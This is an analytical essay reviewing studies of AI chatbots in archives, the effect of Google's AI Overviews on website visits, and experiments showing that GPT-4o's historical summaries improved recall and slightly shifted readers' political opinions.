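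The model now composes the answer. In Maurer's example, the software instructs it to use only the articles that follow. One, from June 1963, concerns construction work, and another is from October 1966. "Built" could refer to the start or the end of the work, so the model has to choose a date or explain the difference. If it gives only one date, readers won't see the ambiguity. The instruction also doesn't prevent the model from drawing on its training.

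Finally, the Luxembourg tool's interface lists every article the tool used, which is more than most printed histories do for a single sentence. But it doesn't show the articles that ranked just below those.

Delépine writes that grounding answers in archival sources avoids the problem of invention, but the public evidence for this is weak. *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025) draws on internal papers that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) obtained from the Parliament, whose archivists had tested models on thirty questions in French. Asked about a first president, Claude answered "Robert Schuman 7", and the ICCL suspects that it had memorised the address of a Brussels café. However, the ICCL's article describes the question once as being about the European Commission and once as being about the Parliament. Schuman was the first president of the Parliament's assembly from 1958,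 so the name may have been right and the 7 a stray reference number. The small number of questions is a better objection, because a system that gets one in ten answers wrong could still answer all thirty correctly.

The historians at the Luxembourg workshop found that the chatbot answered specific questions about people and events well but was vague on broad ones. A query about Gustave Simon brought up both the Nazi governor of occupied Luxembourg and a singer who taught at the conservatoire. The historians liked that the chatbot sometimes reported finding nothing.

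### Finding documents and interpreting them

The most developed criticism of these tools concerns how archives present them. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, Finn and Khosrowi accept that AI can be a powerful way to find documents, for example by bringing together records that share a theme but no keyword. They object that archives also offer interpretation through the same search box, without telling users where finding ends and interpreting begins. Archibot's page had the prompt "Type your search here", followed by an instruction to enter a question. Its suggested questions included "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" A NARA demonstration used the question of how Kennedy's assassination affected the Cold War.

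No single document in an archive answers that last question. A historian would search widely, choose her sources by criteria she could defend, ask who had written each one and why, and compare her findings with other people's research. The chatbot writes its answer from a few passages in seconds. Finn and Khosrowi fear that readers will assume the account comes straight from the records, with no interpretation in between. NARA's own announcement shows how easily this happens. It describes the agency as one that "does not change the records within its holdings or interpret them", but it also promotes a tool that would do some interpreting for the agency.

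Slogans make the confusion worse. The European Parliament's website announced that its historical archives "now speak directly to citizens". Finn and Khosrowi object that an archive is the product of many people's choices, and that even dry administrative records reflect what an institution wanted to show and preserve. The archives' chatbot, Archibot, adds more choices, while the slogan implies that there are none. One LinkedIn commenter seems to have understood it that way, and welcomed Archibot as history that is "not intermediated, is not filtered, not opinionated".

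Finn and Khosrowi argue that chatbots have disrupted something even though most people never understood archives. That ignorance was fairly safe, they say, when human experts did the interpreting, but the same person may now rely on a system that is harder to question and makes more mistakes. They seem right that the system is harder to question, since an archivist can explain why she brought up one box and not another. The claim that it makes more mistakes needs a comparison of error rates. They cite work from 2023 for it, but models have improved a great deal since then, and no known study has put the same questions to an archive's chatbot and its archivists.

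The paper makes a conceptual argument and includes no study of users. The LinkedIn and Reddit comments it quotes show that some people hold the misconception, but not how many, or whether they got it from the slogan.

Finn and Khosrowi advise archives to state whether their tool finds documents or interprets them and, if it does both, to keep the two apart. They also want archives to explain next to the question box how much material an answer rests on. For Archibot, Anthropic advertises 2.1 million documents, but Delépine puts the limit at eight per answer, and Finn and Khosrowi cite a figure of at most ten, from a subset of 75,000 quality-checked files. Archives should also warn users about invented statements, wrong references, safety filters that may suppress a source, and modern ideas that creep into translations of old texts. They could call the output a "document synthesis" instead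 of an answer, drop slogans like "Ask the Archives", and let researchers download their chats to document how they used the tool. These measures are all voluntary, unlike legal safeguards. Finn and Khosrowi also wonder whether a chatbot is the right format at all.

The Luxembourg library's help page already warns that its chatbot reads a limited number of articles, is less exhaustive than a search and can miss relevant information even when the articles contain it. Finn and Khosrowi doubt that such warnings work, because a reader who knows nothing else about the subject can't tell when to apply them. An archive could easily test this by labelling the chatbot's output "answer" for half its visitors and "document synthesis" for the other half, then comparing how many in each group opened a source.

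### Documents that people could not find before

Anyone defending these tools can say that Finn and Khosrowi compare the chatbot with a historian, when the realistic alternative for most people is nothing. In 2024 the European Parliament's archives received 227 requests for records and four study visitors. A citizen in Malta who asks Archibot about a debate in 1965 would never have gone to the reading room in Luxembourg. Delépine points out that she can ask in any of the Union's 24 official languages, including Maltese, even if the document exists only in its original language. These tools are also cheap. Indexing 9.5 million passages cost the Luxembourg library €450, and each question costs about two cents.

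Scanning a document doesn't make it findable, and here AI has done a great deal. The Luxembourg library ran software called Nautilus-OCR, which uses machine learning to correct badly recognised text, over all the historical newspapers it had digitised between 2006 and 2021. It improved 28 million lines. When a garbled surname becomes legible to the search engine, a descendant can type it in, find the page and read the original. (The total doesn't show how much better each line became, or how many people found something as a result.)

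In 2022 NARA used AI to identify the handwritten names in the 1950 census, which counted about 150 million people. Families could search for their relatives by name on the day the records opened. Without an index of names, they would have had to work out where someone lived and go through the sheets for that district. University of Washington's *UW researchers develop AI-powered tool to search millions of government documents* describes a more recent project, GovScape, which covers about ten million PDFs from archived US government websites. People can search it by word, meaning or appearance, so a journalist can look for pages with redactions, which are hard to find with keywords alone.

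AI can also help people read the obscure voices that Sand thinks chatbots flatten. CENL's *National Library of Luxembourg publishes manuscript transcribed with AI technology* (2024) reports on the handwritten memoir of Louis Joseph Zelle, a nineteenth-century Luxembourger who served as an officer in the Dutch colonial army and wrote critically about the period. The library put the memoir online for free with a machine transcription. A transcription can silently skip a line, as Sanjurjo found with the prison registers, but readers who struggle with the handwriting can now get through most of it and check the doubtful parts against the scan.

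This is a strong case for AI in archives but a weaker one for chatbots, because the census index, the corrected newspapers, the memoir and GovScape all take people to documents without composing an account of them. NARA's museum does something similar. According to TechRepublic's *National Archives Embraces AI to Modernize Its Museum* (2026), visitors use portals that work like recommendation engines, and the agency supplied these with AI-generated tags for about two million digital records. Maurer's list of ideas for the Luxembourg tool includes "Maybe only propose semantic search", which would presumably mean showing the articles without a written answer.

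That would leave some people worse off. A beginner may not know what to look for until she has read an answer, and the Maltese reader may need the composed text because the document is in French. The link under her answer is little use unless the archive also translates the document. If she never opens the document, that shows she can't read French, not that she prefers the composed text.

### Whether anyone opens the documents

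The obvious measure is how often people who get an answer go on to open one of the documents under it, but no published figures on this are known for any of the three tools. The closest is Maurer's count of reactions to the Luxembourg chatbot's answers: 2 per cent got a thumbs up, 2 per cent a thumbs down, and 96 per cent no reaction. This is very weak evidence that people liked the answers, and it doesn't show whether they read the articles.

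The institutions could probably find out from their own records how often users open the linked documents, since the links lead to their own sites. They would also need to know who those users were. Internal papers obtained by the Irish campaigners show that the Parliament expected Archibot's users to be "young researchers, researchers, archivists or historians". Such people read documents as part of their work, so a high rate among them would be weak evidence about the general public.

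They would also need a comparison that includes the number of people who open a document, because the share alone could mislead. Suppose that 100 people a week use an archive's search bar and 60 of them open a document. The archive then adds a chatbot, which attracts 1,000 people, of whom 200 open one. The share has fallen from 60 per cent to 20, which looks like displacement, but the number of readers has more than tripled. If the search bar's 60 readers have all moved to the chatbot and half of them now stop at the answer, the chatbot has brought in 170 new readers and displaced 30 old ones. Only an experiment that gave some visitors the answer with its links, and others the links alone, could separate the two effects.

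## Hiding AI summaries from a thousand searchers

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on Google Search. They paid Americans to install a browser extension that removed every AI Overview from some participants' results, leaving the ordinary links in place, and changed nothing for others. The comparison shows how many website visits the Overviews replace, but it is harder to tell whether people wanted those visits replaced.

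### An extension that edits the page

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University recruited participants in January 2026 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension also checked their last 20 days of browsing to exclude people who used the computer mainly for paid surveys. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 took part. The researchers removed 19 people who rated search results for Google.

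The extension randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups and recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The first group, of 396 people, saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension hid the Overviews and moved the ordinary results up so that no gap would reveal the change. It sent every search by the remaining 295 to AI Mode, a chat interface in which Google's Gemini model answers and takes follow-up questions.

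The extension could also detect when Google would have shown an Overview to someone in the hidden group, so Agarwal and Sen could compare those searches with ones where an Overview appeared. They counted clicks to outside websites, excluding advertisements.

| Searches that triggered an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, April draft | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks per search, June revision | 0.37 | 0.62 |
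| Searches without a click, April draft | 72% | 54% |
| Searches without a click, June revision | 73% | 54% |

The extension changed nothing on searches that triggered no Overview, so these searches served as a check. In the April draft, the two groups averaged 0.63 and 0.66 clicks on them, a difference that chance could explain.

The April draft estimated that an Overview reduced clicks by 38 per cent and increased searches without a click by 33 per cent. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) revises these figures to 39.8 and 34.5 per cent. The groups are the same size in both versions, but the number of searches by the normal and hidden groups fell from 70,132 to 68,089. Dropping or recounting that many searches could easily explain such small changes in the averages, and the conclusion is the same in both versions.

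The percentages can make the change sound larger than it was. Out of every 100 searches, 27 led to a website when the Overview was shown and 46 did when it was hidden, so the Overview made the difference in about 19. The other 54 searches ended without a visit even with the Overview hidden. Some of those people presumably read the short extracts under the links or one of the answer boxes that Google has shown for years, and others presumably gave up.

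In the April draft, the average person in the normal group made 98 searches over the two weeks and clicked 16 times on searches that had Overviews. Hiding the Overviews added between seven and eight clicks per person. The groups didn't differ measurably in how many searches they made, so people who saw Overviews were not making up for the lost visits by searching more.

### Which visits disappeared

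The June revision sorts the searches by purpose. Informational searches, made to find something out, were 71 per cent of the total, and hiding the Overview added 0.26 clicks per search that had triggered one. Searches for a particular website or for something to buy showed no clear effect, though there were fewer of them. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* adds that 53 per cent of informational searches triggered an Overview, compared with 15 per cent of searches for a particular site. A question about why Moritz Schlick died is informational, the type of search where Overviews replace the most visits.

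Liz Reid, who runs Google's search business, has said that Overviews mainly reduce "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and leaves at once. If that fully explained the extra visits in the hidden group, that group's visits should have been shorter on average and more likely to end in a return to the results page. But in both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab ended with a return to the results page, and about 18 per cent of visits were over within ten seconds. The time people spent on the websites was also similar.

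These are crude measures of reading, since someone can spend ten minutes on a page and misunderstand it, but they make it unlikely that nearly all the lost visits were worthless.

### Whatever comes first

More than 80 per cent of the Overviews in the April data were at the top of the page. Hiding one of these raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When Google had placed the Overview further down, hiding it barely changed clicks, which averaged 0.68 per search with it and 0.69 without it. The extra clicks went mainly to results near the top of the page. Clicks on the first ordinary result nearly doubled, and the gains shrank further down the list.

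Google decides where an Overview goes, so searches with a low Overview may differ from the rest in ways besides position. Perhaps Google puts the Overview lower when people are likely to want a website anyway. Agarwal and Sen point this out. To isolate the effect of position, a study would have to place the same Overview higher or lower on the page at random.

Still, the result fits a familiar argument about defaults. People often keep what they get by doing nothing, whether or not they would have chosen it. On a results page, the default is to read what comes first, and opening a website takes an extra step. If people had stopped at the Overview because they preferred AI accounts as such, they would probably have looked for it further down the page and missed it when it was gone. There was little sign of either. Agarwal told the podcast host Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews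 on outbound clicks*, that without the prime spot "users don't care about it too much".

But people in the normal group didn't seem to miss the websites either. In the hidden group, the top link drew more clicks than any other, and Google had chosen that link too. The experiment shows that many people will read either kind of source if it is at the top. It can't show that they would rather read websites, because neither version of the page gives the two kinds equal space.

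We can use these figures for a calculation like the one for Marta, the invented reader in Graz. Of every 100 searches with an Overview, 73 ended without a visit, and at least 19 of those would have led to one if the Overview had been hidden. So if we know nothing else about one of those 73 searches, the chance that the Overview prevented a visit is at least 26 per cent.

That doesn't make the Overviews manipulative, since they are in plain view and a satisfactory answer is a good reason to stop reading. But how little people noticed should worry anyone concerned about steering. For two weeks, software removed the AI summaries from the hidden group's searches, which changed how many websites they opened. Afterwards, over 95 per cent of people in the normal and hidden groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. The owner of a search page could presumably make a change of the same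 size in the opposite direction, and just as few people would notice.

### Indifference, saved time and a short trial

In the final survey, the normal and hidden groups both rated Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, information quality and how easy the information was to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews reduce visits to websites without any measurable benefit to users, but the equal ratings could be interpreted in other ways.

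People may be indifferent to whether they read an AI summary or a website. Either will do for the age of an actor or the opening hours of a shop. In that case there is hardly a preference to manipulate, and whoever arranges the page decides what people read. But people can also be indifferent because they don't know what they're missing. Someone who has read only the Overview about Schlick's murder doesn't know what the websites would have told her, so her rating of 4 doesn't compare the two.

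The Overviews may also have saved small amounts of time. About 40 of the average participant's 98 searches triggered one. If each saved 20 seconds, that comes to 13 minutes in a fortnight, a real benefit that people are unlikely to recall in a questionnaire. Agarwal accepts that the survey could have missed a small gain in convenience, but adds that the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings, so the survey could detect some differences. It could evidently detect a large annoyance, but a few seconds saved per search is much harder to detect.

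A search without a click is not always a failure. People who design search engines call it "good abandonment" when someone leaves because the results page has already answered her question. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) explains that this is hard to measure because neither a click nor its absence always means success. Click data cannot distinguish someone who wanted the date of Schlick's death and found it at the top of the page from someone who wanted to know the motive and may have stopped too soon. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* gives an estimate that as many as 68 per cent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website, but that figure does not measure how many of those searches failed.

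Some of the effect may reflect people's tastes. Hiding Overviews added about 0.28 clicks per search for people who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with AI tools, and 0.15 for the rest. That is what one would expect if the first group got more out of the summaries. Age mattered too, with 0.32 extra clicks for participants over 37 and 0.18 for younger ones, so older people were relying on the Overviews more. Both differences are statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. In the plan they registered before the trial, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, promised comparisons by age and by trust in AI but didn't mention comfort, and trust turned out to make no clear difference. (The plan also called for about 1,500 participants. The shortfall hardly affects the main result, for which they had calculated that 125 people per group would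 be enough, but it does weaken comparisons between subgroups.)

The trial lasted only two weeks, but Overviews were already familiar to participants because Google had been showing them to all its American users since May 2024. Afterwards, about 60 per cent of participants kept the extension, and the researchers swapped the groups. People clicked less when they began seeing Overviews and more when they lost them. Even after twenty months of AI summaries, participants went back to opening websites as soon as the summaries disappeared. This is good evidence against a settled preference, at least among those who kept the extension.

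The study can't rule out slower changes. Elster's fox adjusts to a world where the grapes are always out of reach, but these participants could get to the websites at any time by scrolling down. Someone who has never had to compare three websites may find it tedious when she needs to. Sen thinks people could learn to scroll past the Overviews, or Google could move everyone to something closer to AI Mode.

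### People who wouldn't stay in AI Mode

The participants whose searches all went to AI Mode did notice the change, and they left the study at a much higher rate than the others. Some uninstalled the extension. Others added a second extension that put a short code into each Google address to bring back a plain page of links. Agarwal and Sen counted people as having left when this code first appeared.

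Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the normal group across all searches. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, so the real difference may be larger. Ratings were also lower, at 2.9 out of 5 for both satisfaction and information quality, and 3.2 for ease of finding information.

Because of the departures, these numbers are only suggestive. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but people who like to open websites had more reason to abandon AI Mode, and those who remained may have been people who click little anyway. The survey also missed many of the people who disliked AI Mode most, so the average opinion of it was probably even lower than the ratings.

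This is weak evidence that people reject AI accounts, because the extension sent every search to AI Mode, even when someone only wanted to reach their bank's website, and a conversation is a poor way to get there. Participants also hadn't chosen AI Mode, whereas people who open a chatbot want to use one. At the end, trust in AI-generated information was about the same in all three groups. Some participants installed software to undo the switch to AI Mode, which was obvious, but none resisted the invisible removal of AI summaries, although it also changed what they read.

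### What Pew counted

Agarwal and Sen studied paid volunteers at desktop computers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses a more representative group of 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. That month, 58 per cent of them made at least one search that produced an AI summary. Pew repeated the group's 68,879 searches in April to see which produced a summary, then checked where each person had gone next.

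People clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits to a page with an Overview and on 15 per cent of visits to a page without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on 1 per cent of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one. These click rates are much lower than in the experiment, partly because Pew counted only the next page a person opened.

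The drop from 15 to 8 per cent is similar to Agarwal and Sen's result, but it couldn't establish on its own that the Overviews were responsible. Google tends to show them for long searches and for questions. In Pew's data, 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word produced one, compared with 8 per cent of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "who shot Moritz Schlick" may be content with a line of text on the results page, whereas someone who types the name of a newspaper wants to go to its website. These two people would click at different rates even if Overviews didn't exist.

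Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues reanalysed Pew's data to deal with this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). They controlled for the length of each query, whether it was a question, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and each person's own habits, and the difference remained. They still make no causal claim, because people who type similar words can want different things. Another weakness is that an Overview Pew found in April may not have been there in March. Google called the method flawed when Pew first published. Agarwal and Sen's experiment has neither problem, and it found a difference in the same direction.

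The figure of 1 per cent may be the most important one for original documents, since anyone who defends AI accounts as a way into the documents is counting on readers to follow the links. Agarwal and Sen report in *ProMarket* that links inside Overviews drew about 8 per cent of all clicks in their own data, so some readers do use them. But Chapekis and colleagues note that on a phone an Overview may display no sources until the reader taps for more, so its sources can be even less visible than those behind Marta's small grey icon.

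### Visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes the daily views of its articles, so outsiders can look for the effect of Overviews without Google's help. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) made use of the feature's staggered release. Google began testing Overviews in the United States on 22 March 2024 but didn't bring them to India, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil until 15 August. The researchers tracked views of 52,262 English Wikipedia articles and of the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese.

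Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the change in views of the English articles and subtracted the change in the other languages, which they used as an estimate of what would have happened without Overviews. The average English article fell from 1,458 views a day before 22 March to 1,216 afterwards, a loss of 242. The average article in the other languages lost about 21. The difference of roughly 221 views is 15 per cent of the English starting figure. Across the whole sample, they estimate the loss at about 11.5 million visits a day.

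The size of that estimate depends heavily on subtracting views rather than percentages. English articles start with nearly ten times as many readers, so they lose far more views in any general decline. A rough calculation from the averages in the paper gives a fall of about 17 per cent for the English articles and 14 per cent for the others taken together. On that basis the Overviews would account for a drop of only 3 or 4 per cent. Some general decline was to be expected, because every article in the sample had been among the thousand most viewed on at least one day before the test began, and such popularity fades. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan defend counting views because websites earn their money by the view, and they also test a model that works in proportions. Even so, the 15 per cent estimate looks shaky. Agarwal and Sen raise a different doubt, that something else in 2024 may have reduced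 readership of the English edition more than the others.

The decline was largest for articles on culture and much smaller for science and technology. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025), which looked at page views without this kind of comparison group, reported a slight fall in some scientific categories in the second half of 2024 but left open whether language models contributed to it.

### Websites, witnesses and documents

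Most of the pages that lost visitors in these studies were not primary documents. But a reader who skips a Wikipedia article also misses its footnotes, which might have led her to such documents. Pew found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15 per cent of the sources cited in AI summaries. Government websites supplied 6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of the links in ordinary results. That category includes the US National Archives, but also tax forms and weather forecasts.

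AI search doesn't always draw people away from its sources. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compared Reddit forums that Google allows its Overviews to cite with adult forums that it doesn't. After Overviews arrived, daily comments in the citable forums rose by 12 per cent relative to the others, mainly in discussions of opinions, advice and personal experience rather than facts. Posts about personal experience are the closest thing in these studies to a witness's own words, so it is encouraging that a summary could increase interest in them. However, commenting isn't the same as reading a source, and most of the gain disappeared once Google introduced AI Mode.

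Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Beyond Search*, that people visited more different websites each week after they took up chatbots, and that the increase lasted. We wouldn't expect this if chatbots simply replaced websites. But people chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, and a person may well start using one because she has just begun a project that requires a lot of reading. The finding fits people who use AI to explore a subject, just as the Google experiment fits people who want a quick answer.

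A test at *The Washington Post* came closest to the design an archive would need. Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, some readers who searched the newspaper's website saw ordinary results, while others also saw an AI answer above the results, citing up to five articles. Both groups searched the same collection. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), which analyses 37,561 of these readers, reports that AI search made their collective attention more diverse. Diversity here means how evenly attention spreads over the collection, which can increase whether each reader opens more articles or fewer. The *Post*'s old articles are primary documents for anyone studying the events they covered, but people searching a newspaper's website in the weeks around a presidential election were probably looking for the news.

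None of these studies let people choose between an original document and an AI account, and it is hard to predict how the Google result would apply to that choice. A scanned court file takes much more effort to read than a web page, so a summary at the top might replace a larger share of the visits. But far fewer people would have opened the file even without a summary. Even with ordinary websites, which anyone can read in a minute or two, more than half of the searches ended without a visit when the extension hid the Overview.

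## Summaries of a strike and a student protest: what readers learned and how their opinions moved

Someone who reads only an AI summary may still learn a good deal. Daniel Karell, Matthew Shu and Keitaro Okura of Yale University and Thomas Davidson of Rutgers University tested this with accounts of two events in American history. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports that people remembered more facts from an AI model's texts than from Wikipedia. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI texts also shifted people's political opinions slightly, although every text was factually accurate.

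### Two events, each in four versions

The researchers chose events that few Americans know in detail. In the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, about 65,000 workers from many industries unsuccessfully stopped work for five days. The Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups formed around San Francisco in 1968, wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of colour. It succeeded, and many universities set up departments of Ethnic Studies.

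The main experiment had 1,912 participants, who resembled the American population in age, income, education, politics and several other respects. They each read a text of six to eight paragraphs about each event and were randomly assigned to different versions. One group read Wikipedia's articles, which the researchers had lightly edited to match the length of the AI texts. Another read default texts by GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's latest model at the time. The researchers produced these by telling GPT-4o that it was a historian and teacher and asking it for a summary.

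The remaining two groups read a liberal or a conservative version, also written by GPT-4o. To produce each slant, the researchers gave the model questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with liberal or conservative answers filled in, and then asked for the summary. The model wrote as someone with those opinions might, but kept to the facts.

This design separates two kinds of bias. Latent bias is an unrequested slant in a model's ordinary answers, which could appear in the default texts. Prompted bias comes from instructing a model to take a point of view, as in the liberal and conservative texts.

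The researchers also told half the people in each group whether an AI or humans had written what they were about to read. After reading each text, everyone answered factual questions about the event and gave opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice.

(The published count of participants doesn't quite add up. Of the 2,008 people who finished, the researchers report dropping 115 for spending less than thirty seconds on a text, which would leave 1,893. The recall results were much the same with all 2,008 included, so little depends on this.)

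### More correct answers from the AI texts

People who read the default AI texts answered more factual questions correctly than people who read Wikipedia (Cohen's d = 0.48). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the AI texts would outscore a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

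Telling people that an AI had written the texts made no significant difference to their scores. *Value attributed to text-based archives generated by artificial intelligence* points out that people may think less of AI writing because of the text itself or because they know an AI wrote it. Neither seems to have hindered learning here, and the readers who knew they had an AI text scored slightly higher than the others.

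Readers of the slanted AI texts also scored higher than Wikipedia readers, and those who read the conservative version scored slightly higher than readers of the other AI versions. The gain from the default texts appeared at every level of income, education and digital literacy. The gain was uncertain for Black participants, only 115 of whom were in that analysis. Karell and colleagues conclude that reading AI summaries need not widen gaps in knowledge, although unequal access to AI could.

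They had found the same effect, again with a d of 0.48, in a smaller study of 193 people, who read about the Seattle strike in either a ChatGPT summary or a text adapted from a web page by labour historians at the University of Washington. The design favoured the AI, because the researchers had used ChatGPT to write five test questions from the historians' text and then, in a separate session, gave it the questions and answers and told it to cover them in its summary. The historians had written their page without knowing there would be a test. Karell and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been a best case for AI.

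The main experiment removed most of that advantage. GPT-4o wrote its summaries without seeing the questions, and the researchers chose questions that a reader of any version could answer. But ChatGPT drafted those questions too, from a set of texts that had three AI versions for every Wikipedia version. If ChatGPT tends to ask about the facts that GPT-4o tends to emphasise, some of the AI's lead comes from the choice of questions, because a fact that is present in two texts can be much easier to spot in one of them. Historians who had seen none of the texts could have written a more neutral test.

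Still, the AI texts may have been easier to learn from because they were easier to read. Their sentences tended to be shorter than Wikipedia's, and they scored as more readable on two standard formulas. Wikipedia articles have many authors who add and qualify things over the years, and an article the researchers trimmed to length may read less smoothly than one a model wrote at that length. But the study covered only two events, so it can't establish that readability was the reason.

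The size of the effect is not unusual for studies of AI and learning. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines twelve trials of learning aids based on language models and finds an average gain in knowledge of 0.53 on a similar scale. The results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly produce anything from a large loss (−0.81) to a very large gain (1.88), and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. So the gain that Karell and colleagues found applies to their texts and test, and a different text or test could give a very different figure.

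### A tenth of a point

Shu and colleagues scored opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), with 3 as moderate and 4 as somewhat liberal. They averaged each person's answers across the two events.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d | Readers with a statistically significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – | – |
| Default AI | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 | No ideological group taken separately |
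| Liberal AI | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 | Conservatives only |

(The researchers calculated the differences before rounding the averages.)

Shu and colleagues describe the effect of the default and liberal texts as a shift from a moderate stance to "leaning towards a somewhat liberal stance". For the default texts, that wording fits only because the two averages, 3.47 and 3.57, fall on either side of 3.5, the halfway point between moderate and somewhat liberal. The averages for the default and liberal texts, 3.57 and 3.67, also differ by a tenth of a point, but nobody would call that a change of stance, because both are above 3.5.

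A shift of a tenth of a point is equivalent to one reader in ten answering one step further towards the liberal end while the other nine answer as they would have anyway. With an effect size (d) of 0.14, a randomly chosen reader of the default text would give more liberal answers than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54 times in 100.

The default text's effect is small and uncertain. A rough calculation, assuming four groups of about 478 people, gives a 95 per cent range of 0.01 to 0.19 of a point, so the true effect could be almost zero or nearly as large as that of the liberal text.

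The default text also had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. Splitting the sample into three makes every estimate less precise, so these tests would miss an effect of a tenth of a point more often than not. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, and found moderate support for no effect in each group. If the default text moved none of them, the overall difference was probably due to chance. The evidence that the liberal text had an effect is much stronger, because that text moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 of a point.

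Shu and colleagues write that latent bias can influence opinions about as much as prompted bias. This is true for the conservative text, which moved readers almost the same distance as the default text but in the opposite direction, while the liberal text moved them twice as far as the default.

Karell told the science writer Eric Dolan that he had half expected to find no effect (Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). He thinks the effect appeared because the events were unfamiliar, and that summaries of the attacks of 11 September 2001 would probably have changed nobody's mind. That limits the finding, but people mostly look up what they don't already know, so they will often ask a chatbot about the kind of event where a short text can change their opinions.

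Small shifts in opinion might add up over many questions. Karell says they "could compound" in Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), the press release for the study. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. But shifts can fade within a day or stop after the first few texts, and Shu and colleagues asked for opinions only right after people read the summaries. Researchers would have to follow the same readers for months to find out whether the shifts add up.

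### How an accurate text can lean

A writer can slant an account of a strike without inventing anything, for example by giving the strikers' grievances two paragraphs and the city's fears one, or by opening with the hungry families and leaving the mayor until later. Shu and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this kind of slant and found that its default summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and riots against Black Americans, tended to have a liberal framing. The tendency remained when they removed the instruction to act as a historian and teacher.

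Whether this makes GPT-4o biased depends on the comparison, and Karell and colleagues say they don't regard any source, including Wikipedia, as unbiased. The experiment shows only that the choice between the two texts affected readers' opinions. It had no group that read nothing, so GPT-4o may have pushed readers towards liberal opinions, Wikipedia may have pushed them the other way, or both.

Summaries can also be slanted without anyone intending it. Text prediction alone favours the most common stories, as Sand saw with Saipan. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* adds that rules against offensive output can keep models from discussing sensitive subjects, particularly those that concern marginalised groups. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) raises the risk that models trained on present-day text will project today's assumptions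 and norms onto the past. A summary of a 1919 strike could be fair by today's standards but give little idea of how frightening a general strike seemed to many people fifteen months after the Russian Revolution.

Prompted bias is usually something a user asks for. In this experiment, however, the people who read the slanted texts had not written the instructions and could not see them. They were in the same position as customers of a company that gives its chatbot hidden instructions about how to describe events. Between the liberal and the conservative versions, the average opinion differed by 0.31 of a point, or a d of roughly 0.4. That is three times the effect of the default text, and whoever writes the instructions can produce it without changing a single fact. (xAI has changed its instructions for Grok several times, and the chatbot's politics have changed with them.)

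Readers would have trouble noticing either kind of bias. They could check every date and number in the default text and find nothing wrong. To see the slant, they would need another version to compare it with, and even then they would have to decide which one was slanted. Karell contrasts chatbots with Wikipedia, where anyone can look up who changed an article and what the editors argued about. By the visibility test, the influence is hidden, although a latent bias may have no manipulator behind it. A company that knows its model is biased and doesn't care could still be negligent in Klenk's sense.

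A label that only names the author does not help readers find the slant in a summary. Karell and colleagues report that labels made no significant difference to recall, but Shu and colleagues' main article gives no separate figures on whether labels changed the effect on opinions. The nearest evidence comes from *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, in which Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about public policies such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. People who knew that an AI had written the message were no harder to persuade.

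Readers of all three AI versions recalled the facts better than readers of Wikipedia did. Readers of the conservative version did slightly better than the other two AI groups, but their opinions moved in the opposite direction. So the facts that people learned didn't themselves determine which way their opinions went. A reader who judges an account by how much she learned from it would trust the slanted text with good reason, but that test doesn't detect slant.

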